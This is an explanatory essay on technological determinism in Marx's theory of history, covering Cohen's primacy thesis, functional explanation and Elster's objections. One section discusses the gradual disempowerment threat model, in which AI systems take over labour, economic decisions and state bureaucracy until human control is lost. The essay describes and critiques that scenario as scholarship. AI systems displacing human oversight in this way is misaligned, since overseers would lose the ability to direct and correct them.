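# Technological determinism in Marxism and in arguments about AI disempowerment

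## What technological determinism claims

Technological determinism is a family of views that technology develops largely on its own course and shapes the society that uses it. Readers have long associated the idea with Karl Marx, who tied the tools of an age to its class structure, and scholars have debated the link since at least the 1920s. The idea has recently returned in writing on artificial intelligence, where some authors expect competition to move decisions from people to machines whether or not anyone wants this.

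In the 1950s, an American machine shop that wanted to automate its metal cutting could record a skilled machinist's movements on tape and play them back, or it could have engineers write the instructions in an office away from the shop floor. The two methods left different people in charge of the work. The manager, the engineers who designed the controls, or the customers who paid for them might have made the choice. Or perhaps automatic cutting had one best form, which everyone would have found sooner or later.

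A manager at a firm in 2026 might have to decide whether AI agents, software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, should only draft purchase orders or also sign them. The decision is formally hers, but if her competitors' agents already sign orders and she loses business every time an order waits for a human signature, it is less clear how much choice she has.

### Autonomy, shaping and inevitability

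A critic who calls a view determinist may mean any of three claims. The autonomy claim is that each invention grows out of earlier ones by a technical logic, with little influence from politics, class or culture. The shaping claim is that technology changes how people work, govern and live more than other causes do. The inevitability claim is that the outcome will happen whatever people want or do.

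In *Marx and the Machine* (1984), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie distinguishes the claim that machines make history from the claim that technical change is autonomous. He points out that anyone who calls technology the "prime mover" of history needs both claims. If social forces determine which machines engineers build, the machines only pass on the effects of those forces.

Technology can shape society without being autonomous. Cars changed where millions of people live, but they spread partly because governments chose to build motorways and permit suburbs. An outcome can also be inevitable without technology being autonomous. When the front rows of a stadium stand up to see better, the rows behind them have to stand too, until everyone is standing and no one has a better view. Nobody chose that result, although it came from each person's choice to stand. Much of the case against determinism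 consists of showing that people made choices along the way. This is evidence against autonomy, but it is much weaker evidence against the claim that people under pressure would have made the same choices anyway.

Definitions of technological determinism differ in how many claims they include. The historian Ronald Kline gives a strict definition, in which technology develops by an internal logic, independent of social influence, and determines social change. The political scientist Bruce Bimber's is stricter. He reserves the term for views on which laws, not human decisions, fix the course of history, and technology itself drives the changes those laws describe. By his definition, a writer who attributes social change to greed or class interest, with machinery as the instrument, is not a technological determinist.

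Other scholars treat technological determinism as a matter of degree. Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx distinguish "hard" determinism, which places the power to cause change in technology itself, from "soft" determinism, which treats technology as one strong cause among economic, political and cultural ones. The political scientist Allan Dafoe counts a claim as determinist if it gives more than the usual weight to technology's tendency to run on its own and to shape society. Nearly everyone is a determinist to some extent under the moderate definitions, while almost nobody is under the strict ones. The moderate sense is more useful for comparing Karl Marx with recent arguments about AI, as long as one keeps track of which determinist claim is being discussed.

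### How the label became an insult

Dafoe observes that scholars mostly use the term "technological determinism" critically, to dismiss certain theories and findings. He wants to reclaim the term because he thinks his moderate version of the view is valuable.

Critics object to technological determinism partly because of historical evidence and partly for political reasons. Historians who looked closely at particular inventions kept finding rival designs and competing interests where a determinist would expect a single path. The political objection is that if technology determines history, no one is responsible for it, and a manager who replaces skilled workers can claim that the technology required it. Marxists had a further reason for unease. *The Violence of Abstraction* (Sayer, 1987) takes up the Italian philosopher Lucio Colletti's charge that later Marxists had reduced "production"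 to technique. It adds that this way of thinking helped shape the economic policies of ruling communist parties in the USSR and elsewhere.

Suspicion of technological determinism has not spread far beyond universities. The historian G. Pascal Zachary observes in *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (*Technology and Society*, 2026) that American politicians and AI executives routinely describe AI as a force that acts on society from outside, while specialists describe technology as something society shapes. His main example is an October 2025 video lecture by Senator Bernie Sanders, who warned that AI could wipe out the working class. But Sanders also proposed a 32-hour week and higher taxes on the wealthy, which would be pointless if he thought the outcome unavoidable. He accepts that technology shapes society but rejects the claim that its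 effects are inevitable, and using the label "technological determinism" for both claims obscures the difference.

Zachary revives the political theorist Langdon Winner's complaint, made some 25 years ago, that the specialists' methods work well for reconstructing past choices but offer little help with current issues. He concludes that the constraints technological systems impose deserve more attention.

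### Marx's vocabulary

The Marxist debate centres on a long paragraph in the Preface to Marx's *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859), where he set out what he called the "guiding principle" of his studies. The principle depends on a few terms.

Productive forces are what people use to produce: tools, machines, raw materials, and human labour power with its skill and knowledge. Production relations are relations of effective power over labour power and the means of production. A loom is a productive force, while the mill owner's power to decide which wage workers use it and for how long is a production relation. The labour process is how people organise and control work at the point of production. MacKenzie reports that Marx listed its simple elements as purposeful activity, the objects on which people work, and the instruments they use.

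Marx argues in the Preface that people enter into production relations "appropriate to a given stage" in the development of their productive forces. Together these relations form the economic structure of society, which is the foundation for law, politics and the corresponding forms of consciousness. The relations help the productive forces develop until the forces outgrow them. The relations then become "fetters", and an era of social revolution begins. For example, a guild rule that limits how many looms a master may own does little harm while cloth comes from small workshops, but it becomes an obstacle once power looms exist. Marx adds that no social order perishes before it has developed all the productive forces it has room for, and that new relations never replace old ones until the material conditions for them have matured.

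Marx had put the idea more crisply twelve years earlier in *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847), a polemic against the French socialist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon. He wrote that the hand-mill "gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill "society with the industrial capitalist". This sentence helped give him his reputation as a determinist, but its history is doubtful. MacKenzie cites the medievalist Marc Bloch, whose work suggests that feudal lords used their power to influence which mill was used, trying to suppress hand-mills because a central water-mill gave them a better chance of exacting dues.

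### Two readings of Marx

Determinists read the Preface literally. Marx writes that production relations are independent of people's will, and that observers can establish changes in the economic conditions of production with the precision of natural science. In 1921 the economist Alvin Hansen called Marxism a "Technological Interpretation of History". That year Nikolai Bukharin, a leading Bolshevik theorist, published a book that equated the productive forces with technology and derived the form of society from them. Later, *The Handmill Gives You the Feudal Lord* (Shaw, 1979) argued that Marx was a determinist, and the philosopher G. A. Cohen defended the primacy thesis, the claim that the level of the productive forces explains the production relations.

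MacKenzie objects that the text supports this reading only if we equate the productive forces with technology and suppose that they develop independently of production relations. Even Shaw grants that labour power, with its skills and knowledge, seems to be the most important productive force, so "productive-force determinism" would be a more exact name. MacKenzie thinks this concedes a great deal, because if conscious, planning workers are among the forces, then people make history at least as much as machines do. That may be too quick, since skill and knowledge can accumulate across a society without anyone steering the process, much as a language changes without a plan. Counting labour power among the forces weakens the claim that machines make history, but it does not by itself show that anyone controls the process.

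Some evidence for the opposing reading comes from the same book, *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847). Just before the remark about the mills, Marx insists that social relations are "just as much produced by men" as linen or flax. Later in the chapter, he calls machinery "merely a productive force" and the modern workshop a social production relation, and he says the workshop came first. In his account, merchants gathered workers under one roof after overseas trade had built up capital and landlords had driven peasants off the land. He also claims that from 1825 almost all new inventions came out of collisions between workers and employers, with a new machine after every important strike. He gives no count of inventions to support this, and on the same page he attributes the original need for machinery to a market that hand labour could no longer supply. Still, both market demand and labour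 conflict are social causes, not a logic internal to technology.

MacKenzie finds the same order of events in the first volume of *Capital* (1867). Capitalists first took over work as they found it. Impoverished spinners and weavers kept their old methods, often in their own homes, but a merchant now owned the wheels and looms. Employers next brought workers together and divided up their tasks. Output rose, but production still depended on handicraft skill, which skilled workers could use to resist. Employers then introduced machines, which took over much of that skill. On this account, new social relations led to new ways of organising work, and these changes prepared the way for machines.

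A determinist can reasonably answer that the passages on strikes and workshops concern which machine appears and when within one type of society, whereas the Preface concerns the replacement of one type of society by another. A strike may explain why a machine arrived in a given decade without explaining why no country with steam-powered industry stayed feudal. This answer preserves some determinism over the long run, but it gives up the claim that technology develops autonomously, at least for the capitalist era. MacKenzie concludes that, on a strong determinist reading, Marx's general statements are markedly inconsistent with his detailed analyses.

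Some of the disagreement is about what "determine" means. MacKenzie, following the critic Raymond Williams, points out that the verb can mean either to compel or to set limits. If the productive forces set limits, steam power rules out some kinds of society, and people can still fight over the rest. Peter Stillman, who regards economic determinism in Marx as a myth, notes that interpreters have used the Preface to support versions of determinism ranging from hard to soft.

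Sayer's objection is more basic, because it concerns whether the theory can be stated at all. The Preface does not define productive forces, and Marx explains the economic structure only as the total of production relations. The clear definitions come from later writers, including Cohen. According to Sayer, Marx in practice treats the same thing as a productive force under one description and a production relation under another. His example is the minute division of labour in early workshops, which first made them productive and later held back machine industry. Sayer therefore also doubts that production relations can be defined by who owns the productive forces. If he is right, "the forces explain the relations" cannot be an ordinary causal claim, since a cause must be separate from its effect. Sayer defends this view of Marx's philosophy by arguing that it makes better sense of how Marx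 uses his words, and does not try to prove it from the texts. A drawback of his reading is that it leaves Marx without a testable general theory of history.

### The argument about AI

Recent arguments about AI disempowerment claim that people could lose control of their societies without any machine revolt. In this process, called gradual disempowerment, human influence over the economy, culture and states shrinks as AI replaces human participation in them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises the version that Kulveit and colleagues published in 2025. In this version, AI systems take over labour and then economic decisions, AI-generated content changes the course of culture, and states come to run on an AI bureaucracy that is effective but gives citizens no real part in government. Institutions slowly stop serving human interests, and the change is practically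 irreversible. Such arguments usually attribute the process to competition, since firms and states that keep people in charge are supposed to lose ground to those that do not.

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, calls these scenarios essentially determinist. He grants that they include economic, political and cultural life, but objects that every feedback in them makes matters worse and that society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. This is a strong objection to the claim of inevitability, because people who see their livelihoods disappearing may well organise. It is weaker as an argument that the scenarios treat technology as autonomous, because someone can believe that managers, voters and generals choose every step and still expect rivalry to push most of their choices in the same direction.

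Dafoe has proposed that military and economic competition makes some determinist claims true. Whether he is right matters as much for Marx as for AI, because in the Preface Marx describes production relations giving way to the growth of the productive forces but doesn't specify what makes them give way. The question is then whether the arguments about AI have the same faults as Marxist determinism or rest on a stronger mechanism.

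## Cohen's case that productive forces explain social relations

In *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), G. A. Cohen tried to explain why production relations give way when the productive forces outgrow them, which Marx had not explained in the Preface. He argued that rational people who are short of things, and clever enough to find better ways of making them, will gradually produce more, and that in the long run they will not put up with an economic order that stops them.

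Cohen called this an old-fashioned version of historical materialism, Marx's theory of history. Few Western Marxists were defending it at the time. The philosopher Andrew Levine and the sociologist Erik Olin Wright wrote in *Rationality and Class Struggle* (1980) that the livelier schools of Western Marxism had in effect abandoned the Preface. One reason was its association with Soviet policy. Cohen wanted a theory that was broadly faithful to Marx and met the standards of analytic philosophy, the English-speaking tradition that prizes clear and explicit argument. He wrote in his foreword that a less ambiguous theory is easier to criticise, and that he did not regret this.

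### The argument step by step

Levine and Wright divide Cohen's reasoning into separate theses, some of which he had left unnamed. The version below also spells out his three starting facts.

1. People are at least somewhat rational. When they know how to satisfy a pressing want, they tend to do it.
2. People live in scarcity. They can satisfy few of their wants without effort.
3. People are intelligent enough to improve their situation.
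4. So the productive forces tend to grow throughout history (the development thesis).
5. Any given level of the productive forces is compatible with only a limited range of production relations.
6. As the forces grow, they eventually reach a level that the existing relations no longer suit. The relations then hold back, or "fetter", the forces.
7. People will not accept this loss indefinitely, so they change the relations.
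8. The new relations are the ones that best suit further growth from the level already reached.
9. So the level of the productive forces explains the production relations, to a far greater extent than the relations explain the forces (the primacy thesis).

Cohen argues that a given level of productive forces is compatible with only a limited range of social relations. For example, he says slavery could not be the general condition of workers in a society that runs on computers, because workers educated enough to operate the machines would revolt successfully. But he grants that social relations also limit productive forces, since a society built on slavery could not develop computers. Compatibility alone therefore does not show that the forces explain the relations, rather than the reverse.

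Cohen derives the priority of the productive forces over social relations from the development thesis, which is the claim that the forces tend to grow throughout history. Because of this tendency, when forces and relations no longer fit, the relations change. In principle a society could also restore the fit by going back to simpler technology, but Cohen thinks people do not give up productive gains except in extraordinary circumstances. He argues at some length that the decline of the Roman Empire does not refute this.

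The primacy thesis explains production relations functionally, by their tendency to promote the growth of the productive forces. Many philosophers distrust functional explanations, but most objections to Cohen's premises would apply even if such explanations were legitimate.

### Material and social properties

Cohen's productive forces are the means of production, labour power, and the scientific knowledge that people apply in producing things. He excludes anything that merely makes production possible. A soldier who guards peasants from raiders may save the harvest, but his work is not a productive force because it meets a social need and does not help grow the crop. Cohen also holds that the productive forces are not part of the economic structure. Levine and Wright therefore describe his view as technological determinism, rather than the economic determinism people often suppose it to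 be.

This classification depends on a more general distinction between the material and social properties of things. The material properties of a spinning machine include how much yarn it can spin and how much skill it takes to run. Its social properties include who owns it and whether it earns a profit. If a capitalist sells the machine to a cooperative, its social properties change, but it spins as before. Cohen needs this distinction to describe the forces without mentioning the relations, which Sayer thinks is impossible. Cohen also believed the distinction had revolutionary value, because if profit is a social property, people can abolish it and keep the machines.

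In *Review of G. A. Cohen, Karl Marx's Theory of History*, Tomlinson denies that Marx opposed the material to the social. He cites the *Theses on Feuerbach* (1845), where Marx bases his new materialism on "sensuous human activity" and calls the human essence the ensemble of social relations. Tomlinson concludes that "material" and "social" are two names for the same activity. He also objects that Cohen puts the prime mover of history outside history, and that a book about technology should have analysed the concept of technology.

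Tomlinson may be right about the young Marx, but his argument does not show that the distinction is useless. We can say how fast a machine spins without saying who owns it. The more serious difficulty is that a machine's technical features can reflect a conflict over control. David Noble argued that this happened with automatic machine tools. If it did, a purely material description of the machine would include the outcome of the conflict without mentioning the conflict itself.

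### Whether the theory leaves room for choice

Cohen denied that his theory makes people powerless. He wrote in a footnote that if the socialist revolution is inevitable, it is inevitable "because of what men, being rational, are bound to do". Ben Burgis defends him on this point in *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen* (2022), noting that many causal claims are about probability, not necessity. Burgis compares Cohen's predictions to the supply and demand curves of introductory economics, which are useful even though not everyone is rational.

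The comparison works better for the slow growth of the productive forces than for revolutions. A few careless buyers make little difference in a market of millions, but a revolution is a rare event that depends on particular people acting together at a particular time.

Cohen's answer refutes the charge that history bypasses people's choices, but it does not make the future any more open. If reason will sooner or later lead people to the same choice, the outcome is predictable even though the choice is theirs. Tomlinson calls the theory deterministic for this reason, and quotes Cohen's assurance that miscarriages of historical progress "are guaranteed not to occur". Cohen does expect people's choices to leave them better off, unlike those of the standing crowd in the stadium.

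### How capitalism replaced feudalism

Cohen pairs each broad type of economic structure with a size of surplus, the output left after the producers have met their own needs.

| Surplus the productive forces can yield | Economic structure |
|---|---|
| None | Society without classes |
| Some | Class societies before capitalism, such as those based on slavery or serfdom |
| Moderately high | Capitalism |
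| Massive | Society after classes, in which producers jointly control the surplus |

Classes need a surplus, because one class lives by taking it from another. Cohen also thinks that a small surplus will grow only in a class society. Peasants who kept their whole harvest would be unwilling to go hungry to build a mill, but a lord who takes part of the harvest can use it to build one because the peasants go hungry, not him. Cohen admits that feudal lords and slave owners mostly did little to encourage better methods, but he maintains that their rule was still the best arrangement for growth available at the time.

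Capitalism becomes possible when the surplus is large enough for owners to invest repeatedly in new equipment. From then on, feudal relations increasingly hold back growth, and capitalist relations replace them. Market competition then forces owners to keep investing and workers to accept the hardship that investment requires. Cohen thinks industry could not have developed as quickly in any other way, because workers would never freely impose this hardship on themselves.

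Cohen concludes that a socialist revolution in a country without a massive surplus will end with capitalism restored. He published this prediction 13 years before the Soviet Union dissolved, and events there seem to bear it out. But the Soviet Union also industrialised a largely peasant country without capitalists, which counts against the claim that only capitalism can build up the productive forces. Levine and Wright had already objected that Cohen never considers a class society that pursues growth without producing for exchange.

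Another philosopher with the same surname, Joshua Cohen, doubts in *Minimalist Historical Materialism* that the level of the productive forces alone explains why capitalism appeared. He relies on letters Marx wrote late in life about Russia. In England, most country people were peasants who owned small plots. This system raised output until further growth required larger farms where many people worked together. Peasants could in principle have pooled their land, but because each owned a plot separately, the realistic route was for many to lose their land, by force or through competition, and work together for wages. In Russia, village communes held the land in common, so Marx thought peasants there might move to large-scale farming without first losing their land and becoming wage workers.

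The Russian alternative remained hypothetical, and Lenin later argued that the communal peasantry had become a foundation of Russian capitalism. Joshua Cohen does not endorse all of Marx's reasoning, but he draws a plausible lesson from it: the state of the productive forces may explain why farms had to become larger, but to explain why they became capitalist, we also need to know who owned the land beforehand.

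### Whether people had reason to innovate

The rest of the argument depends on the development thesis. Levine and Wright accept that people are rational and dislike scarcity, but they ask whose scarcity matters. Feudal lords fought each other for territory, so they were always short of revenue, retainers and weapons. This gave them reason to take more from the peasants and to encourage better farming. Peasants would have gained more by keeping what the lords took than from better farming. Levine and Wright suspect that most peasants would have preferred complete stagnation without lords to slow progress with them. They add that medieval people at times had nearly as many holy days as working days, so they may not have been short of leisure.

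If this is right, feudal relations themselves created the pressure to improve production. That would damage Cohen's argument, because he needs a reason for the productive forces to grow that applies under any relations. Otherwise the relations would explain the growth that he uses to explain them.

The historian Robert Brenner has argued since the 1970s that social relations before capitalism mostly discouraged innovation. Peasants who held their own land could feed their families without selling much. Growing a little of everything was safer than specialising in one crop and buying bread, since a bad year could ruin a specialist. Lords collected rents and labour services by legal right or by force, so the surest way for a lord to become richer was to press his tenants harder, or to seize more land and tenants, and to spend the proceeds on armed men. Lords had little to gain from investing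 in new methods, because serfs had little reason to use them well and a lord could not simply replace his serfs. On Brenner's account, steady improvement began when English tenants had to compete for leases and sell their crops to pay the rent.

Cohen can partly answer this, because the development thesis describes a tendency over the whole of history and so allows for centuries of slow progress. Levine and Wright themselves agree that feudal Europe had some impulse for technical change. But the longer the stagnation the thesis allows, the harder it is to say what would refute it. Brenner can also explain why growth sped up when it did, which a permanent fact about human nature cannot do.

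In *Marxism and the Course of History*, Ellen Meiksins Wood quotes a related point by the philosopher John Gray. In a market economy, firms that keep using inefficient technology lose customers and eventually fail. Gray says that nothing similar operated in the societies Marx called Asiatic or in the socialist command economies. He concludes that Cohen uses a mechanism found in only one economic system to explain how one system replaces another. Wood agrees that this mechanism is unique to capitalism and remarks that Marx made the point first. Their objection is strong against a theory of all history, but it doesn't affect the narrower claim that competition drives technical change in economies that already have it, which is enough for arguments about AI and competing firms.

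Joshua Cohen disputes the step from individual rationality to social progress. Suppose that two villages share a drainage ditch that needs clearing every spring. If both clear it, each gains 3. If neither does, each gains 1. If only one does, it gains 0 and the other gains 4. In any single year, each village does better by staying at home, whatever the other does, so both reason correctly and the ditch stays blocked.

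Cohen replied in a 1988 article written with the philosopher Will Kymlicka. According to Joshua Cohen, they pointed out that the material environment might force people to deal with each other repeatedly, in ways that lead rational people to cooperate where growth requires it. Suppose that each of the two villages clears the ditch every year until the other fails to, and then stops for good. A village that stays at home one year gets 4 that year and 1 every year after, instead of 3 every year. Cooperating is then rational for both villages if each values next year's gains at least a third as much as this year's.

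Joshua Cohen conceded that he had overstated his original criticism, but he was not persuaded. Scarcity does not guarantee that people will meet under conditions that favour cooperation. Even when they do, cooperation need not be the only stable outcome, because if each village expects the other to stay at home, staying at home is the best response every year. He concluded that the development thesis also depends on the natural environment having eliminated the societies that blocked progress. G. A. Cohen and Kymlicka could leave it to historians to discover whether this happened, but the thesis would then no longer follow from rationality, scarcity and intelligence alone.

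### Whether an interest in change is enough

Levine and Wright mainly object to the claim that people will change relations that hold back the productive forces. They argue that an interest in change does not give people the capacity to bring it about, meaning the organisational, ideological and material resources that a class can use in a struggle. Cohen answers that these resources follow from the interest. In his view, a class that can make production thrive attracts allies from other classes, while one that cannot tends to lack the confidence to rule and soon loses power.

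Levine and Wright reply that growth of the productive forces can also weaken the working class, which is supposed to transform social relations. Better transport and telecommunications make it easier for owners to spread production across countries and set workers in one place against workers in another. Managers can keep technical knowledge to themselves. Workers are also divided by race, nationality and type of job. Levine and Wright see no general law guaranteeing that the pressures toward unity will prevail.

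Even well-organised workers might decide that a revolution would require too much sacrifice. Each of them would benefit from success whether or not they took part, so a purely self-interested worker would leave the danger to others. Levine and Wright think that people do join revolutions, largely to express their anger, values and solidarity, but that obstructing the productive forces does not reliably give people these motives.

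Their objection is especially strong for modern capitalism, because Cohen does not think capitalism stops technical progress. He criticizes it for using higher productivity to make more goods when it could reduce unpleasant work. This may be wasteful, but people rarely risk their lives to avoid working longer than necessary.

Levine and Wright use classical China as their example of a society that lacked anyone able to change it. On the traditional Marxist account, the state was centralised, the ruling class absorbed the merchants, and the peasants lived in scattered communities. The social relations held back the productive forces, but no class could replace the rulers, so the economy stagnated. Levine and Wright say that only the external assault of Western capitalism broke the power of the ruling class.

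The example supports Levine and Wright against Cohen, since the internal process he describes did not occur. But the pressure that ended the stagnation came from societies with more developed productive forces. Levine and Wright also grant that revolutions often follow defeat in war, and that a state sometimes loses because its productive forces have fallen behind those of its rivals. A theory based on rivalry between societies could therefore keep part of Cohen's conclusion without assuming that the people who want change can make it.

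### Why one set of relations and not another

The primacy thesis also requires the new relations to be the best available for growth. In *Freedom Rising* (1987), the philosopher Debra Satz objects that several arrangements might suit growth equally well. The productive forces could then rule out some arrangements but not determine which of the rest arises. She adds that this matters because the arrangements can differ greatly in how much freedom they allow.

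Panichas and Hobart (1990), in *Marx's Theory of Revolutionary Change*, doubt that the theory can explain any change from one kind of society to another. They argue that a functional explanation applies only within fixed background conditions, and that in Marx's theory the form of ownership that defines each epoch supplies these conditions. They conclude that an explanation that works within feudalism cannot also explain its end. Cohen could answer that his background conditions are scarcity and human rationality, which do not change when an epoch ends. The objection is therefore weaker against Cohen's version of Marx than against theirs.

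### Cohen's later doubts

In the 1980s Cohen developed reservations about his theory and reformulated it in two ways. The first concerned what it means for relations to hold back the forces. If it meant that growth stopped, the theory would predict very few revolutions, since even rigid class societies rarely stagnate completely. He proposed instead that relations obstruct the forces when output follows a lower path than it would under different relations. He also suggested that the measure might have to be the standard of living, broadly understood, rather than national product. A socialist who suspects that capitalism grows faster would need such a measure to argue that socialism is better.

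Joshua Cohen finds the new version too vague to test. Living standards could be higher on average while the poorest people are worse off, and the theory does not specify whether progress depends on the average or on the poorest. If a higher path of average income is enough to count as progress, the theory no longer implies that people's lives will become less harsh.

Cohen's second revision narrowed what the theory has to explain. He had come to think that Marxists neglected people's need for an identity, which religion often meets. In what he called restricted historical materialism, religion and culture may develop for noneconomic reasons. The theory covers them only where they affect the economy, and on this view they cannot stop the growth of the productive forces.

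Joshua Cohen goes further and asks about changes in property that don't affect growth. G. A. Cohen had accepted in 1978 that the level of the productive forces does not explain why one society before capitalism had slaves and another had serfs. Becoming a serf is a large change for a slave, although free peasants also became serfs as Roman slavery declined. If the two systems served growth equally well, the restricted theory doesn't explain the change. It also wouldn't explain whether people or machines make the decisions in a firm, unless that affected how much the firm could produce.

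## Functional explanation and the missing mechanism

Marx held that the productive forces explain the production relations, but he also held that the relations control how the forces develop. Capitalist ownership, for example, pushes mill owners to buy better looms. If capitalism causes looms to improve, it is hard to see how the state of the looms could explain capitalism.

Cohen's solution was functional explanation, which accounts for something's existence by its tendency to have a certain effect. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster replied that Cohen never showed how this tendency causes the thing to exist. Essays by both men appear in Roemer's *Analytical Marxism* (1986), a collection named after the school that tried to restate Marx using modern philosophy and economics.

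### How an effect can explain its cause

Cohen's everyday example is the shoe industry, where factories are large because large factories make shoes more cheaply. He proposes that the factories grew because the industry was already one in which growth would lower costs. The lower costs themselves could not have caused the growth, since they came after it. But the potential to lower costs existed before any factory expanded, so it can help to explain the expansion, much as a glass's fragility before it is dropped helps to explain why it breaks.

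The same reasoning applies to production relations. A peasant society may reach a level of technique at which capitalist relations would raise output. Cohen thinks this fact, which holds before any capitalists exist, explains why capitalism arises. The relations then promote the growth of the productive forces, as Marx said. The forces still explain the relations, because their level of development determines which relations would promote further growth.

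Cohen notes that the argument needs this last step. If a society's dominant ideology determined which relations would promote growth, the relations might still exist because they promoted growth, but the productive forces would no longer have priority.

Cohen explains law in the same way. A factory owner can keep other people out of his factory because the law gives him the right to, so Cohen accepts that law determines economic power. But he adds that the legal system contains such rights because they sustain that kind of economy. He also allows that relations which now hold back the forces may survive for a time, because they suited the forces until recently and the ruling class has managed to keep its position.

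Showing that something is useful does not show that it exists because it is useful. Cohen imagines ten communities that are close to falling apart because they have no religion. A prophet visits all ten, but only one accepts his teaching, and the other nine perish. The surviving community needed a religion, but it adopted one because its members liked the prophet's looks.

### Consequence laws

Usefulness alone therefore cannot support a functional explanation, but Cohen thinks that a general law, called a consequence law, can. An ordinary causal law states that whenever A happens, B follows, while a consequence law states that whenever A would bring about B, A happens. Elster abbreviates this as "If (if A, then B), then A". If A is the growth of factories in the shoe industry and B is lower costs, the law would be that factories grow whenever growth would lower costs.

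We can test a functional explanation by comparing industries. If factories grow in industries where size saves money, and stay small where it does not, we have some reason to think that the savings explain the growth. Cohen argues that we can reach this conclusion before we know whether managers planned the expansion or competition removed the smaller firms.

### Elster's objection

Elster set a stricter standard in *Explaining Technical Change* (1983). On his definition, the function Y that a practice X has for a group Z explains the practice only if it meets five conditions:

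1. Y is an effect of X.
2. Y benefits Z.
3. The people who produce X do not intend Y.
4. The members of Z do not recognise Y, or at least do not recognise that X causes it.
5. Y maintains X through a causal feedback loop that passes through Z.

The sociologist Robert Merton suggested that the rain ceremonies of the Hopi, a Native American people, strengthen the group by bringing its scattered members together. This explanation might meet the first four conditions. To meet the fifth, we would have to show that the stronger group keeps the ceremonies going, perhaps because its members put pressure on anyone who stays away. Elster thinks Marx and many later Marxists left out this step.

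The third and fourth conditions exclude things people do on purpose. If a government builds a road to help trade, its intention explains the road, and we don't need a functional explanation. Elster therefore requires a process that works without anyone aiming at the result, and he says natural selection is such a process in biology.

He also argues that a consequence law could be true without explaining anything, because a third factor might cause both the practice and the conditions that make it useful. His example comes from the historian Paul Veyne's work on the ancient world. Under severe inequality, poor people resigned themselves to their position because this was easier to live with than constant resentment. Their resignation was useful to the rulers, who would otherwise have needed more force. Under moderate inequality, people neither resigned themselves nor revolted, so the rulers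 had less need of their resignation. The law "whenever resignation would be useful to the rulers, resignation occurs" would then be true, but the usefulness did not cause the resignation, because severe inequality caused both.

A real mechanism may also fail to operate in a particular case. Suppose rulers persuaded their subjects to accept inequality whenever the subjects began to doubt it. The consequence law would then hold because the rulers were ready to persuade them. But subjects who already accepted inequality would not need persuading, so the law would not explain their acceptance.

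Elster came to think that these problems do not rule out Cohen's proposal in principle. He had believed that one could improve a functional explanation only by replacing it with a causal one. He changed his mind after considering a regime that lets talented workers rise into the ruling class. Their talent makes the regime prosperous, and prosperity creates more openings and makes the regime seem legitimate. People then try to rise individually instead of joining a revolt, which keeps social mobility going.

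An observer might know only that social mobility occurs where it would bring prosperity. If she learned that prosperity leads to openings and legitimacy, she would have a better functional explanation, but she would not yet know how legitimacy leads back to mobility. Elster concludes that Cohen's proposal is hard to fault "on the level of principle", but he considers functional explanation second-best because supplying the missing step would turn it into an ordinary causal explanation.

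Elster's practical objections are harder to answer. The rise of capitalism seems to be the only case of the consequence law that is supposed to explain it, and one case cannot establish a law. It is also unclear how anyone could tell when capitalist relations first became the best for growth, or when they will stop being the best. He thinks researchers would do better to look for the mechanism than for more cases.

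A further danger is that almost anything looks useful over some period of time. Cohen complains that Marxists who think the state serves capitalism treat every state action as evidence for this, including welfare payments and legal protection for trade unions. Both might help capitalism indirectly, but someone has to show that they do. Elster (1984) argues in *Ulysses and the Sirens* that an unplanned process cannot accept losses now for the sake of later gains. If the state survives because it benefits capitalists, policies that harm them should make it disappear or change before any long-term benefits arrive. Explanations that appeal to long-term benefits therefore tend to become conspiracy theories, because they require someone to be planning ahead.

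### Knowing that before knowing how

Cohen's main reply is that we often know that one thing explains another before we know how. A child can know that a match lit because someone struck it without knowing anything about friction or oxygen. Before Darwin, people could reasonably think that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly. Someone who knew no genetics but saw insect species repeatedly develop resistance to new pesticides would conclude that resistance develops because it protects the insects.

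The reply shows that an explanation can be sound without the full mechanism Elster demands, but it gives less support to historical materialism. Naturalists before Darwin could compare thousands of species, while Cohen admits that historians may never find cases of adaptation as clear as the biological ones. Many of those naturalists believed that a divine designer had fitted animals to their surroundings. They were right that the usefulness of hollow bones helps to explain why birds have them, but wrong about why, which led them to expect species not to change. In the same way, a Marxist who is right that relations of production tend to suit the productive forces could be badly wrong about what would happen to a society that had no rivals, or whose workers could not organise.

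Cohen calls his own answers to this problem "not very satisfactory" and writes that no one has given good ones. Class struggle may bring about the change, but he grants that this leaves open what makes the new class act and what ensures that it wins.

Justin Schwartz's *Functional Explanation and Metaphysical Individualism* defends functional explanation while accepting Elster's requirement of a mechanism. Schwartz argues that this requirement supports functional explanation better than Cohen's laws do, because laws alone cannot adequately account for such explanations. He rejects Elster's complaint that they require strange collective agents, such as "Capital", with purposes of their own. He argues that the complaint relies on an implausible version of the view that social explanations must refer to individuals, one that denies that social phenomena exist at all.

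Market competition shows why a functional explanation doesn't need a collective agent. Williams (2004), in *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9*, a set of annotated seminar papers, quotes Elster as saying that "there can be no objection" to explaining firms' behaviour by natural selection. A comment in the same document adds that this selection works through the choices of managers, owners, buyers and sellers. The explanation is still functional, because nobody needs to have chosen the successful practice in order to make the firm profitable. Elster was more cautious in his 1986 essay, citing the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter for a vigorous rebuttal of the idea that firms literally evolve by differential survival.

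On Schwartz's approach, historical materialism needs a mechanism that could work on whole societies. Whether one exists is a historical question that general arguments about explanation cannot settle.

### Four ways to fill the gap

Cohen describes four kinds of "elaboration", his term for an account of how a functional explanation works. He applies each of them to factories or ideas, but they fit whole societies less well.

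In a purposive elaboration, people see that a change would be useful and make it for that reason. Managers who know that larger factories are cheaper build larger factories. Elster would call this an intentional explanation, so part of his dispute with Cohen is about words.

Deliberate action explains some of what Marxists want to explain. Cohen cites the historian Christopher Hill on English nobles and gentry who defended the bishops in 1641 because they doubted they could control the state without the church. But these people were protecting an order that already benefited them. Deliberate action could explain the rise of capitalism only if people intended changes that happened to promote growth. English landlords who evicted peasants to create larger farms wanted higher rents, and did not need to care what best suited England's productive forces.

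A Darwinian elaboration does not require anyone to understand the benefit. Some firms might expand because their owners think size brings prestige, or without planning to. If large factories are cheaper, these firms survive and the others fail, so the average factory becomes larger. Cohen adds that the savings would then explain why the industry as a whole changed, but not why any particular firm grew.

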